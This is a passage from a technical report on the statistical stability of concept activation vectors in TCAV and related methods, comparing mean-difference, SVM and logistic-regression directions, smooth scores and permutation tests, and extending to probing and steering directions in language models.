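The vector's stability depends on how large these terms are compared with $D^2$, where *D* is the distance between the true averages. Suppose each term equals $D^2$. When the examples vary in many directions of a high-dimensional space, the two sampling errors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true difference. The squared length of the computed vector is then about $3D^2$, because the true difference, the error in the concept average and the error in the random average each contribute about $D^2$.

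Two vectors computed with the same concept images but different random sets share the first two of these parts, so their cosine is 2/3, or 0.67. If both sets are redrawn, the vectors share only the true difference, and their cosine is 1/3, or 0.33. The cosine between a computed vector and the true difference is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, an angle of 55 degrees. An analyst who redraws only the random set would see 0.67 and could overestimate the vector's stability.

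More generally, let $\rho_c$ and $\rho_r$ be the two terms divided by $D^2$. Then

$$\text{stability, concept images fixed} = \frac{1 + \rho_c}{1 + \rho_c + \rho_r}, \qquad \text{stability, both redrawn} = \frac{1}{1 + \rho_c + \rho_r},$$

and the cosine with the true difference is the square root of the second expression. The next table starts from the example and enlarges the sets.

| Sets | Stability, concept images fixed | Stability, both redrawn | Cosine with true difference |
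|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Twice as many random images | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Ten times as many random images | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited random images | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Ten times as many of both | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

With unlimited random images, the usual test, which redraws only those images, shows perfect stability even though the vector is still 45 degrees from the true difference between the concept and random populations. Doubling both sets of images brings the vector equally close to that difference. Redrawing both sets is a more useful test, because the square root of the resulting cosine similarity estimates the cosine between a single vector and the direction that unlimited examples would give. This test still does not detect confounders such as grass, which are part of the true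 difference.

The formulas also give a rough estimate of how much FastCAV's published stability would fall if the concept images were redrawn along with the random ones. If both kinds of image vary equally and the sets are equal in size, a stability of *s* falls to 2*s* − 1. For ConvNeXt-XXL, 0.83 would become 0.66. For ViT-H/14-CLIP, 0.60 would become 0.21, and a single vector would have a cosine of about 0.45 with the average direction over many redraws. The drop would be smaller if concept images have more compact activations than random ones, as Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect.

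A weighted average helps explain why trained classifiers are less stable. The SVM's vector is a difference between two weighted averages, as described earlier. If the weights of the random images are $\gamma_j$ and did not depend on the images, the error from the random set would have a total variance of

$$\operatorname{tr}(S_r) \sum_j \gamma_j^2,$$

which is smallest when all weights are equal. If only half of the images had any weight, and shared it equally, the variance would double. In a real SVM, the weights also change with the random set, including those of the concept images. The weighted concept average therefore moves even though the concept images stay the same, whereas FastCAV's concept average does not.

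Sharing a random set can also distort comparisons between concepts. Suppose that the true differences for "striped" and "wooden" are perpendicular, and that both vectors have the error terms from the example. If the two vectors use the same random set, they share its error and have a cosine of 0.33, although the concepts are unrelated. *Explaining Explainability* avoids this by averaging concept similarity only over pairs of CAVs with different random sets.

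### A theorem for logistic regression

Trained classifiers have no equally simple variance formula. Wenkmann and Garreau (ICML 2026) derived an approximate formula for logistic regression when the concept set stays fixed and the number of random images, *N*, grows. They measured variability by total variance.

Their theorem concerns the weights $w_N$ of logistic regression with a penalty on the squared length. It requires four assumptions:

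- Random activations lie on every side of the concept average, so no flat boundary through that average has all of them on one side.
- The offset $b_N$ falls at the right speed to compensate for the growing imbalance between the sets. Formally, $N e^{b_N}$ approaches a finite constant.
- The weights approach a fixed vector $w_\infty$.
- Extremely large activations are rare enough. Bounded activations always satisfy this condition.

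Under these assumptions,

$$\sqrt{N}\,(w_N - w_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma),$$

meaning that the scaled error approaches a normal distribution with a fixed covariance matrix Σ. With one more technical condition, the total variance is then about tr(Σ)/*N*, so ten times as many random images reduce it by a factor of ten. The sensitivity of a class output is a dot product with the vector, so its variance falls at the same rate.

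The theorem gives the speed at which the weights settle, but it relies heavily on its third assumption, that they do settle. Wenkmann and Garreau say they checked the assumptions on data.

One of their intermediate results also shows what the weights settle on. In this report's notation, with λ for the strength of the penalty and *z* for the activations of a random image, it gives

$$w_\infty = \frac{n_c}{\lambda}\left(m_c - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[z\,e^{w_\infty \cdot z}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{w_\infty \cdot z}\big]}\right).$$

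This is again a difference of averages. Apart from their number, the concept images affect the vector only through their plain average $m_c$, as in FastCAV. But each random image's weight grows exponentially with its score along the vector, so the random images that look most like the concept count most. A strong penalty shortens $w_\infty$, which evens out the weights and brings the direction close to the plain mean difference. Uneven weights reduce the effective number of random images, which fits the lower stability of logistic regression.

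The theorem applies when the number of dimensions stays fixed and *N* grows without limit. The experiments used at most 300 random images, while one of the layers tested, the second stage of ResNet-50, outputs 401,408 activations per image if flattened. With so many dimensions, a flat boundary through the concept average can have all 300 images on one side, so the sample cannot resemble the limit in the theorem. For layers of this size, the measurements are better evidence than the theorem.

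Wenkmann and Garreau also state a theorem for the hinge loss, but its limit is a poor model of an SVM-CAV. Their loss averages over all examples, so the concept images' share shrinks to nothing as *N* grows. A zero vector with an offset of −1 then gives every random image zero loss, and this is the best solution in the limit. A result they prove for kernel SVMs is more useful, because that loss gives both sets equal total weight. Applied to a linear SVM without an offset, it limits the total variance to

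$$\frac{2K^2}{\lambda^2 N},$$

where *K* is the largest possible length of an activation vector. This holds for any *N*, although with a weak penalty the limit may be too high to say much.

### Measured variance as the random set grows

The experiments covered images, tabular data, text and combined image-text models. For images, the concepts were striped, zigzagged and dotted. For tabular data, a small network predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the concepts were male and female. For film reviews, the concepts were groups of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. For each *N* between 10 and 300, Wenkmann and Garreau computed 50 vectors from random sets drawn with replacement from one large pool, and repeated this ten times.

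They then fitted a curve of the form *a*/*N* + *b* to the total variance. The constant *b* is the variance that would remain however many random images were added. The table gives the fits for two layers of ResNet-50 and two of BERT.

| Network and layer | Hinge loss | Logistic regression | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer2 | 3.01/*N* + 0.488 | 7.71/*N* + 0.100 | 7.24/*N* + 0.011 |
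| ResNet-50, layer3 | 2.12/*N* + 0.538 | 5.58/*N* + 0.064 | 4.13/*N* + 0.000 |
| BERT, encoder 2 | 2.69/*N* + 0.215 | 4.02/*N* + 0.121 | 2.42/*N* + 0.000 |
| BERT, encoder 4 | 3.02/*N* + 0.298 | 4.27/*N* + 0.096 | 3.27/*N* + 0.000 |

Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that the variance falls roughly as 1/*N* for all methods and types of data. An exact 1/*N* law would give a 97% fall between *N* = 10 and *N* = 300. On layer2 of ResNet-50, the fitted variance falls by 95% for the mean difference, which is close to this law, and by 86% for logistic regression. For the standard classifier, which uses the hinge loss, it falls by only 37%, from 0.79 to 0.50, so the conclusion does not fit that classifier on this network.

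These variances suggest that the vectors had unit length, since the total variance of unit vectors cannot be much above 1. If so, the stability is one minus the variance. At *N* = 60 on layer2, it is 0.46 for the hinge loss, 0.77 for logistic regression and 0.87 for the mean difference. Schmalwasser and colleagues' rerun on ResNet50, which used other layers and many more concepts, gave 0.40, 0.65 and 0.79. Two groups working separately ranked the methods in the same order and found fairly similar values, so stability is the best-supported advantage of the mean difference after speed.

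The small floors in the fits may not be real. The variance of a mean difference is exactly proportional to 1/*N*, but dividing the vector by its length changes the variance to the form *k*/(*N* + *k*), which falls more slowly at first. With *k* = 60, the variance is 0.86 at *N* = 10 and 0.17 at *N* = 300. A curve of the form *a*/*N* + *b* through these two points has a floor of 0.14, although the true variance goes to zero as *N* grows. This could explain why the fit for the concept "male" at one layer of the tabular network has a floor of 0.21 even with the mean difference, and why the fit for logistic regression on ResNet-50 has a floor of 0.10.

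The hinge loss's floor of 0.49 is too high for that explanation. A curve of the form *k*/(*N* + *k*) that starts at 0.79 would fall to 0.11 at *N* = 300, far below the fitted 0.50. The solver's random order may be responsible, because adding images would not shrink the difference between two runs on the same images unless the solver also came closer to the exact solution.

Wenkmann and Garreau tested different random seeds for the fit and found that the curves of variance against *N* nearly overlapped. They conclude that the random images are the main source of variation. However, the overlap shows only that the amount of variation is about the same for each seed, and the vector itself could still change with the seed. The test also used the tabular network, whose layers are much smaller. Refitting on the same 120 images with 30 seeds would measure the solver's contribution directly, and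 anyone with an existing SVM pipeline could do it in minutes.

### Variance for the same amount of computation

Wenkmann and Garreau also used the tabular data to plot the variance against the time needed to compute a vector. The time grew in proportion to *N* for logistic regression, the hinge loss and the mean difference, but at very different rates. The mean difference had the lowest variance at any given computing time. To get a stable vector, they therefore recommend using the mean difference with as many random examples as the available computing time allows. For stable TCAV scores, they recommend averaging several runs instead.

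To support this advice, they cite Schmalwasser and colleagues and write that the mean difference is about 46 times as fast as logistic regression, but that figure comes from the comparison with an SVM. In the rerun that included logistic regression, FastCAV was about 300 to 1,300 times as fast, so the correct figure would have supported the advice more strongly.

On large image networks, the forward passes matter more than the fitting time, and the mean difference needs fewer of them. According to the variance fits for layer2 of ResNet-50, reaching a total variance of 0.15 takes about 52 random images with the mean difference and 154 with logistic regression. At 100 images a second, the extra images add about one second per random set, or 8.5 minutes for 500 separate sets. If the hinge loss's variance really has the floor estimated by the fit, it would not reach 0.15 with any number of images.

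These numbers apply to one layer of one network. On the tabular data, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the layer, the scaling of the activations, the strength of the penalty and the optimiser. The variance always fell as *N* grew, but its size changed with these settings, so they advise recalibrating the number of random images for each new network or layer. A stronger penalty made logistic regression more stable, as expected if it brings the vector closer to the mean difference. An analyst who wants to keep a trained classifier could increase the penalty to gain some stability, but would probably lose some accuracy.

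### Varying the number of concept images

Most of these experiments kept the concept images fixed because labelled examples are scarce, while random images are easy to obtain. In further tests, Wenkmann and Garreau instead drew concept sets of different sizes from one pool and recomputed the vector each time, keeping the procedure for the random images fixed.

Larger concept sets made the vectors more stable on images, tabular data, text and CLIP. The sensitivities also became more stable, but the TCAV scores followed a less regular pattern. The results are plotted without fitted curves, so it is hard to say how many concept images are enough. Wenkmann and Garreau point out that a larger set can still represent the concept poorly.

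This test needs a pool of images much larger than the sets drawn from it. Two sets of 60 images, each drawn without replacement from the same 120, share 30 images on average, which roughly halves the variance of the concept average compared with drawing new images each time. Broden has 120 images per texture, so using concept sets of 60 would make the vector look more stable than it is.

The variance formula also suggests how to divide the effort between the two sets. If concept images and random images vary equally, the lowest variance for a given total cost comes from

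$$\frac{n_r}{n_c} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a concept image}}{\text{cost of a random image}}}.$$

If finding a concept photograph takes 10 seconds and processing a random image takes 0.01 seconds, the best ratio is about 32 random images per concept image. For 60 striped photographs, that means about 1,900 random images, or 19 seconds of forward passes. Using 1,900 random images instead of 60 cuts the total variance of the mean difference by 48%. Unlimited random images would cut it by only 50%, so reducing it noticeably further would require more striped photographs.

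## How many vectors a TCAV score needs

Analysts usually average a TCAV score over many vectors, so any time saved per vector is multiplied by the number of vectors. The lower of the two earlier estimates for the last convolutional layer of ResNet50 was 0.23 seconds per SVM-CAV. At that rate, the 30 vectors per concept in *Explaining Explainability* take about 7 seconds, and the 500 that Kim and colleagues typically used take almost two minutes. Computing 500 vectors for each of 48 concepts takes about an hour and a half.

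Computing a single vector from many more examples could save time. The score doesn't always become more precise as examples are added, even though the variance of the vector falls roughly as 1/*N* with the number of examples *N*.

### Inputs near zero sensitivity

The TCAV score counts only the sign of each picture's sensitivity. Suppose that one picture's sensitivity, over repeated draws of *N* examples, follows a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{N}$. The chance of a positive sign is then

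$$p = \Phi(m\sqrt{N}).$$

| Mean sensitivity *m* | *N* = 100 | *N* = 400 | *N* = 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The picture adds 0 or 1 to the count, with variance *p*(1 − *p*). For *m* = 0.05, the variance falls from 0.21 at *N* = 100 to 0.006 at *N* = 2,500. For *m* = 0, it stays at 0.25, the largest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1.

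Wenkmann and Garreau call pictures at or near zero sensitivity borderline points. A large class does not average them out, because all its pictures share the same vector and their signs tend to flip together. If the noise in two pictures' sensitivities has correlation ρ, and both true sensitivities are zero, the covariance of their signs (counted as 0 or 1) is

$$\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

If 20% of a large class is borderline, the score has a standard deviation of 0.10 when ρ is 1 and 0.06 when ρ is 0.5, even with unlimited examples.

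However, a permanent floor like this requires a group of pictures with a true sensitivity of exactly zero. If the true sensitivities are spread smoothly around zero, fewer of them lie within the noise as *N* grows. For example, if all pictures share the same noise, and *g* is the density of true sensitivities at zero, the variance of the score is about $g^2/N$, so it goes to zero at the same rate as the variance of the vector.

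Wenkmann and Garreau report that the variance of the score falls and then levels off in many settings. They fitted curves of the form *a*/*N* + *b* to this variance, as they did for the vectors. The table also gives the resulting fall in variance between *N* = 10 and *N* = 300.

| Network and layer | Logistic regression | Fall | Mean difference | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer2 | 0.040/*N* + 0.0013 | 72% | 0.043/*N* + 0.0003 | 90% |
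| ResNet-50, layer3 | 0.078/*N* + 0.0006 | 90% | 0.055/*N* + 0.0002 | 94% |
| BERT, encoder 2 | 0.295/*N* + 0.0065 | 79% | 0.160/*N* + 0.0003 | 95% |
| BERT, encoder 4 | 0.329/*N* + 0.0226 | 57% | 0.449/*N* + 0.0000 | 97% |

With the mean difference, the variance falls by at least 90% in all four layers, but only BERT's encoder 4 closely follows an exact 1/*N* law. On layer2 of ResNet-50, the floor is more than twice as large as the *a*/*N* part by *N* = 300. These floors all correspond to standard deviations of at most 0.02, so borderline pictures evidently matter little with this method. With the hinge loss, the variance falls by only 34% on layer2 of ResNet-50. The hinge-loss vector also stopped settling on that layer, which explains the plateau at least as well as borderline pictures do. The paper's other hinge-loss fits for these networks repeat the numbers reported for a different method,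 so one set is probably a copying error.

The tabular network supports the borderline explanation better. At its input layer, the fit for the mean difference levels off at a variance of 0.021 (a standard deviation of 0.14), even though the vectors keep getting more stable. At the next layer, it levels off at only 0.0003.

### Averaging the scores of several vectors

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random examples into several sets, computing a vector and a score from each, and averaging the scores. They tested this on images by dividing a fixed budget of 2,000 random examples into *s* separate sets of 2,000/*s* examples each. They repeated each split ten times to measure the variance of the average, and repeated the whole experiment ten times. The variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/*s*. Doubling *s* doubles the number of fits, but it increased computing time by a factor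 of only about 1.5 in their experiments.

Their explanation is that an average of *s* independent scores with variance σ² has variance σ²/*s*. With a fixed budget, though, each vector gets fewer examples as *s* grows, so σ² can grow too. If *R* is the budget and the variance of one score is *a*/*N* + *b*, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{a}{R/s} + b\right) = \frac{a}{R} + \frac{b}{s}.$$

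Splitting therefore reduces only the floor *b*. For logistic regression on layer2 of ResNet-50, the fit predicts a standard deviation of 0.037 with one vector from 2,000 examples and 0.012 with ten vectors from 200 each. For the mean difference on BERT's encoder 4, it predicts 0.015 in both cases. These predictions extrapolate well beyond the 300 examples the fits cover, but they suggest that averaging helps most for classifiers with a large *b*.

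Splitting the examples among several vectors also changes the expected score. A picture with *m* = 0.05 has a 99% chance of a positive sign with one vector made from 2,500 examples. If the analyst instead makes 25 vectors from 100 examples each, the chance is 69% for each vector, so their average has an expected value of 0.69. More 100-example vectors would make the average more precise but would not bring its expected value closer to 1.

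### One vector and a smooth score

Schnoor and colleagues recommend the opposite. Their method, α-TCAV, uses the whole budget for a single vector and replaces the sign count with a smooth function. A picture with sensitivity *S* contributes

$$\Phi(\alpha S)$$

instead of 0 or 1, where α > 0 sets how steeply the function rises. A picture with zero sensitivity contributes 0.5, so a small error in the vector changes the total only slightly. As α grows, the function approaches the sign count, and as α approaches zero, every picture contributes 0.5 regardless of the concept.

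The right steepness depends on how noisy the sensitivity is, which differs between pictures. Schnoor and colleagues therefore divide each sensitivity by its own standard deviation, τ(*x*), before averaging over the class:

$$T_\kappa = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x \in X_k} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x)}{\tau(x)}\right).$$

They single out two values of κ.

- With κ = 1, each picture contributes the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, given the computed one. This assumes that all true sensitivities were equally plausible beforehand. In terms of the original formula, α is $\sqrt{N}/\sigma$, where $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ is the standard deviation of the sensitivity.
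- With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same expected value as an average over *s* vectors that share the same budget, and its variance is no larger. Here α is $\sqrt{N/(s-1)}/\sigma$.

For the mean-difference vector, τ is easy to compute. Take the dot product of the picture's gradient with the activations of every example, and let $\operatorname{var}_c$ and $\operatorname{var}_r$ be the variances of these dot products within the concept set and the random set. If the analyst leaves the vector unscaled, then

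$$\tau(x)^2 = \frac{\operatorname{var}_c(x)}{n_c} + \frac{\operatorname{var}_r(x)}{n_r}.$$

In the striped-picture example, the mean difference is (2, 0), and all four zebra pictures have a sensitivity of 4. For the very dark zebra, with gradient (2, 0.5), the dot products are 6.5, 9 and 11.5 for the striped pictures and 2.5, 5 and 7.5 for the random ones. Both variances are 6.25, so τ is 2.04 and the picture contributes Φ(1.96) = 0.975. For the very bright zebra, with gradient (2, 4), the model's output depends much more on brightness, so τ is 4.90 and the picture contributes only 0.79.

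The sign count gives a score of 1 for this class. The smooth score is 0.91 with κ = 1, and 0.84 with the κ that matches an average over three vectors. Three pictures per set are too few to estimate a variance well, but the calculation is the same for 60.

### What the guarantee assumes

The claim about variance relies on a theorem for the whole class score, including the dependence between pictures that share a vector. Suppose the *s* smaller vectors are independent, normally distributed and average to the single large vector. Then the matched smooth score is the expected value of the averaged sign counts, given the large vector. It has the same mean as the averaged sign counts and a variance that is no larger, because it removes the randomness from how the examples were split into batches.

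Unscaled mean differences average this way when the batches have equal sizes, but SVM-CAVs generally don't. The normality assumption is mild for a single sensitivity, because the sensitivity is a difference between two averages of many dot products. The theorem also assumes that τ is known, so the equality may not hold exactly when τ is estimated.

The averaging method in the theorem also differs from common practice. Schnoor and colleagues divide both the concept images and the random images among the vectors, whereas Wenkmann and Garreau reuse all the concept images for every vector. If 60 concept images and 2,000 random images vary equally, the concept images contribute 97% of the variance of the difference between their means. Averaging over new random sets does not reduce that part of the variance, but τ includes it.

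### Where the two recommendations conflict

The next table compares the methods for one picture and a budget of 2,500 examples, under the same normal model as before. Each entry gives the expected contribution and its standard deviation.

| Mean sensitivity *m* | One vector, sign count | Five vectors, averaged | One vector, smooth, matched to five | One vector, smooth, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
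| 0 | 0.50 ± 0.50 | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 0.50 ± 0.18 | 0.50 ± 0.29 |
| 0.02 | 0.84 ± 0.37 | 0.67 ± 0.21 | 0.67 ± 0.16 | 0.76 ± 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 ± 0.08 | 0.87 ± 0.15 | 0.87 ± 0.10 | 0.96 ± 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.99 ± 0.05 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

Averaging does better than a single sign count for pictures near zero, the case Wenkmann and Garreau had in mind. For *m* = 0.05, averaging does worse because its expected value is further from 1 and its standard deviation is almost twice as large. The matched smooth score has a smaller standard deviation than the average of five in every row, so under this model there is no statistical reason to split the examples. Wenkmann and Garreau did not test a smooth score, though they name more stable versions of TCAV as a goal for later work.

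Schnoor and colleagues have described the reduction in variance both as about one third and as roughly 50%. Its size depends on *m* and *s*. At *m* = 0, the variance falls by 33% to 36% across values of *s*. At *m* = 0.05 and *s* = 5, it falls by 55%.

They tested the method on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs with labelled attributes, using fixed features from a ResNet-18. The experiment covered ten attributes, ten bird classes and three training seeds, with 40, 160 or 400 examples in total. For each combination they drew the examples 250 times and gave every method the same draws. The averaging method split the examples into five batches, so with 40 examples it computed each batch's vector from only eight.

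The matched smooth score had the lowest variance at every budget, and its error was close to that of the average of five. The plain sign count varied most. The concept rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations close to 1 between the matched smooth score and the average of five, and between the κ = 1 score and the sign count. An analyst who only wants to know which concepts matter most would therefore gain little by switching scores.

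The experiment used two reference directions to judge the signs. One was the mean difference between all examples with the attribute and all without it. The other averaged the differences within each species, which removes some of the confounding that occurs when an attribute is more common in some species. The κ = 1 score did best against the first reference, while the matched score was usually better against the second. For some smooth scores, the error against the second reference rose slightly as the budget grew. Less noise made the difference between the two directions more visible, and smoothing cannot correct a vector that points partly towards the species.

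### What a smooth score measures

With unlimited examples, the smooth score and the sign count agree on every picture whose true sensitivity is not exactly zero. A picture at exactly zero still adds a random value to each score, which is either 0 or 1 for the sign count and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for the smooth score with κ = 1. With limited examples, the sign count depends only on how many computed sensitivities are positive, while the smooth score with κ = 1 also depends on how certain those signs are.

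A smooth score of 0.75 could mean either that every picture has a 75% chance of positive sensitivity or that half the pictures are certainly positive and the rest are neutral. A histogram of the individual contributions would distinguish the two cases.

The smooth score also depends on the amount of data. For a picture with *m* = 0.05, the expected contribution with κ = 1 is 0.64 from 100 examples and 0.96 from 2,500. A low score can therefore come from too few photographs of stripes, and smooth scores are not comparable across concepts with very different numbers of examples. The sign count has the same problem, since its expected value rises from 0.69 to 0.99 over the same range.

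Neither score measures the size of the effect. After division by τ, a tiny sensitivity contributes almost 1 if the analyst has enough examples to be sure of its sign.

### Significance with one vector

An analyst with only one vector cannot run the usual t-test, which requires the spread of scores across several vectors. This may matter less than it seems, because the test has a weakness that gets worse with more vectors.

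All the vectors for a concept normally use the same concept images. Suppose these images are an arbitrary collection drawn from the same pool as the random sets, and each random set has the same number of images as the collection. The collection's average differs from the pool's average by chance, and every run repeats this error. At a layer where all pictures of a class have the same gradient, each run gives a score of 0 or 1, and the mean over many runs is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

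With 500 runs, the t-test with its halved threshold of 0.025 counts any mean score outside roughly 0.45 to 0.55 as significant, so about 90% of such meaningless concepts pass, compared with about 60% with 30 runs. Extra runs give a more precise estimate of the mean, but they don't show that the mean would have been different with other concept images.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, found a similar problem in GoogLeNet. They tested concepts that seemed irrelevant to the class, using colours for "apron" and textures for "great white shark". The concepts were significant under TCAV's t-test in 100% of cases, with or without a correction for multiple tests. Some of these results may be real, since nobody knows whether the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks, but a rate of 100% is hard to explain by real effects alone.

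Their alternative is a permutation test. It computes the concept's score once, then shuffles the labels of the examples 500 times, each time fitting a new vector and computing its score. The p-value is the share of these new vectors whose scores are at least as far from neutral as the concept's score. With this test, 5% of the colour results and 13% of the texture results were significant before the correction, and none were significant after it. Pfau and colleagues used the test with their variant of the score, which takes a finite step along the vector instead of using the gradient.

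The permutation test needs only one vector for the concept but up to 500 for the shuffled labels, so it can still take a lot of computation if each vector requires training a classifier. Pfau and colleagues stop the test as soon as the result can no longer become significant. They report that this made their method 4 times as fast as TCAV on average and up to 250 times as fast.

When the vectors are mean differences, shuffling the labels adds very little computation. The sensitivity of a picture is the average of its gradient's dot products with the concept images, minus the average for the random images. Shuffling only changes which average each dot product goes into, so the dot products can be computed once and reused. With 100 class pictures, 120 examples and 100,352 dimensions, computing them takes 1.2 billion multiplications, or about an eighth of a second at ten billion a second. The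 500 shuffles then require only about six million additions.

The sign count is a poor choice for this test when all pictures of a class have similar gradients, because nearly every vector, real or shuffled, then scores 0 or 1. The smooth score still distinguishes a clear effect from a weak one, but it doesn't replace the test. With κ = 1 and identical gradients, a neutral concept's score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so it falls above 0.9 or below 0.1 a fifth of the time.

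### When each vector takes milliseconds

When vectors are fast to compute, the choice between one and many is mostly statistical. On the lower estimate for ResNet50, 500 mean-difference vectors take 2.5 seconds, but the forward passes take five minutes if each vector uses its own 60 random images. Drawing all the random sets from one pool of 2,000 images cuts the forward passes to 20 seconds, but the sets then overlap, so the vectors' scores are no longer independent and the variance of their average stops falling as 1/*s*.

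Computing a single mean difference from all 2,000 images requires the same 20 seconds of forward passes. The smooth score also needs the dot products between the class gradients and the examples, which take about two seconds for 100 class images. It therefore saves little time over averaging 500 fast vectors. Its main advantages are lower variance and the use of every example in one vector.

Using a single vector could save much more time with an SVM, where 500 fits take between two minutes and two hours by the two earlier estimates. But τ has no simple formula for an SVM. An analyst could estimate it by refitting the SVM on resampled examples, which would use up much of the time saved.

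## Fast concept directions in language models

Researchers who study language models also choose between averaging and training, but they use texts instead of photographs. To find a direction for sarcasm, for example, they collect sarcastic and sincere headlines, run each one through the model and record its activations at one layer. The layer outputs a separate list of activations for every token (a word or part of a word), so they must choose which token to use. They usually choose the last one, because only its activations can depend on the whole text.

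The direction then comes either from the difference between the two averages or from a trained classifier, which this literature calls a probe. The difference of averages is called DiffMean or contrastive activation addition (CAA), but the formula is the same as FastCAV's.

Speed matters less in language models than in image networks. Llama-3.1-8B has only 4,096 activations per token at each layer, compared with 100,352 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, so even a trained probe is quick to fit. The forward passes also take far more computation than the mean difference. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, or 320 billion for a 20-token headline, while adding that headline's activations to running totals at all 32 layers takes about 130,000 operations. The mean difference saves noticeable time mainly when someone has already stored the activations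 and wants directions for many concepts.

### Detecting a concept and steering the output

To detect a concept, the analyst computes the score $v \cdot h$ from a new text's activations $h$ and compares it with a threshold. When $v$ is a mean difference, the simplest threshold is the score halfway between the two averages.

To steer, the analyst adds the vector to the activations while the model is writing:

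$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where α sets the strength. The sensitivity in TCAV is the rate at which an output changes when α starts to rise from zero. Steering takes a step of finite size, and the result is a new text, which people or another language model then have to judge.

A vector that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer a model well. The erasure method LEACE, described earlier, detects a concept along the discriminant direction but removes it along the mean difference. By the same reasoning, trained probes should be better at detection, and mean differences should do relatively well at steering.

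### A logistic probe with a tuned penalty

RAPTOR is a logistic probe designed for both uses. In one test in *RAPTOR*, a linear SVM separated the training texts perfectly in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset. Logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution in such cases, since making the weights longer always lowers the loss. The strength of the penalty therefore affects the direction a great deal, and RAPTOR chooses it separately for each concept and layer:

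1. Shift and scale every activation so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training texts.
2. Fit logistic regression with 100 different penalties, from the strongest to the weakest, starting each fit from the previous solution.
3. Keep the penalty that gives the highest accuracy on a separate set of validation texts. The stronger penalty wins a tie.
4. Refit on the training and validation texts together.
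5. Divide each weight by the original standard deviation of its activation, and scale the resulting vector to unit length.

The last step gives the right classifier for the original activations, but it also means that RAPTOR doesn't approach the ordinary mean difference when the penalty is strong. The weights in step 2 approach the mean difference of the scaled activations, which has already divided each entry by its standard deviation $s_j$. Step 5 divides by $s_j$ again, so the entries of the final vector become proportional to

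$$\frac{m_{c,j} - m_{r,j}}{s_j^2}.$$

Suppose sarcasm raises two activations by 2 each, and their standard deviations are 2 and 20. The mean difference points along (1, 1), while the formula gives (1, 0.01). The second vector is better for detection because it gives the noisy activation almost no weight. But when used for steering, it barely changes that activation, even though sarcasm raises both equally.

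This scaled mean difference needs only sums and sums of squares, so it takes barely longer to compute than the plain mean difference. *RAPTOR* doesn't include it in its comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the probe's advantage comes from training and how much from scaling.

### Recursive feature machines

A recursive feature machine (RFM) starts from a nonlinear predictor and extracts a direction from it afterwards. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, use the following version:

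1. Fit a kernel ridge regression, which predicts a text's label from its similarity to each training text. The similarity of two activation lists is $\exp(-\gamma \lVert h - h' \rVert_M)$, where $\lVert u \rVert_M = \sqrt{u^\top M u}$. The matrix *M* starts as the identity, which gives ordinary distance.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of the prediction at each of the *n* training texts, and replace *M* with the average of their outer products, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top$.
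3. Repeat both steps. The new *M* stretches distances along directions in which the prediction changes quickly.
4. Take the eigenvector of *M* with the largest eigenvalue as the concept vector, and flip its sign if its scores correlate negatively with the labels.

If the predictor were linear with weights *w*, every gradient would equal *w* and *M* would be $ww^\top$. The leading eigenvector of *M* would be *w* scaled to unit length, which is the direction a linear probe with those weights would give. An RFM can improve on that probe only if the concept's effect on the activations is nonlinear.

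Measuring distances with the full matrix takes about $nd^2$ multiplications per round. With 200 texts and 4,096 activations, that is 3.4 billion multiplications, while computing the averages takes 0.8 million additions. Using the 200 gradients instead of the full matrix reduces the multiplications to about 160 million per round. Hsu and colleagues also search over γ, the ridge penalty and the number of rounds, which multiplies the work.

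### Accuracy at detecting concepts

*RAPTOR* compares these methods on six datasets and six instruction-tuned models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, with a separate probe at every layer. The table gives accuracy in percent at the layer that did best on validation texts, averaged over the six models. The untuned probe is logistic regression with a preset penalty, and xRFM is an implementation of recursive feature machines.

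| Dataset | Mean difference | Untuned logistic | RAPTOR | xRFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.0 | 92.9 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Facts about cities | 98.8 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Common claims | 69.9 | 67.1 | 73.4 | 73.7 |
| CounterFact (factual statements) | 79.8 | 80.0 | 84.3 | 82.3 |
| Hate speech | 69.9 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 76.0 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 86.7 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
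| Average | 82.7 | 83.6 | 86.6 | 86.4 |

The mean difference is only 0.9 points behind the untuned probe on average, and it is better on common claims with all six models. RAPTOR is 4.0 points ahead of the mean difference, and tuning the penalty accounts for about three quarters of that gap. A trained probe with a default penalty may therefore be no better than the mean difference, depending on the concept.

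The gap between RAPTOR and the mean difference grows to 7.2 points when averaged over all layers instead of measured at the best one. The mean difference comes closer to RAPTOR where the model represents the concept clearly. Its fixed threshold may also lower its accuracy, since the halfway point is a poor choice if one group's scores vary more than the other's. Reporting the area under the ROC curve as well would have shown whether the threshold matters.

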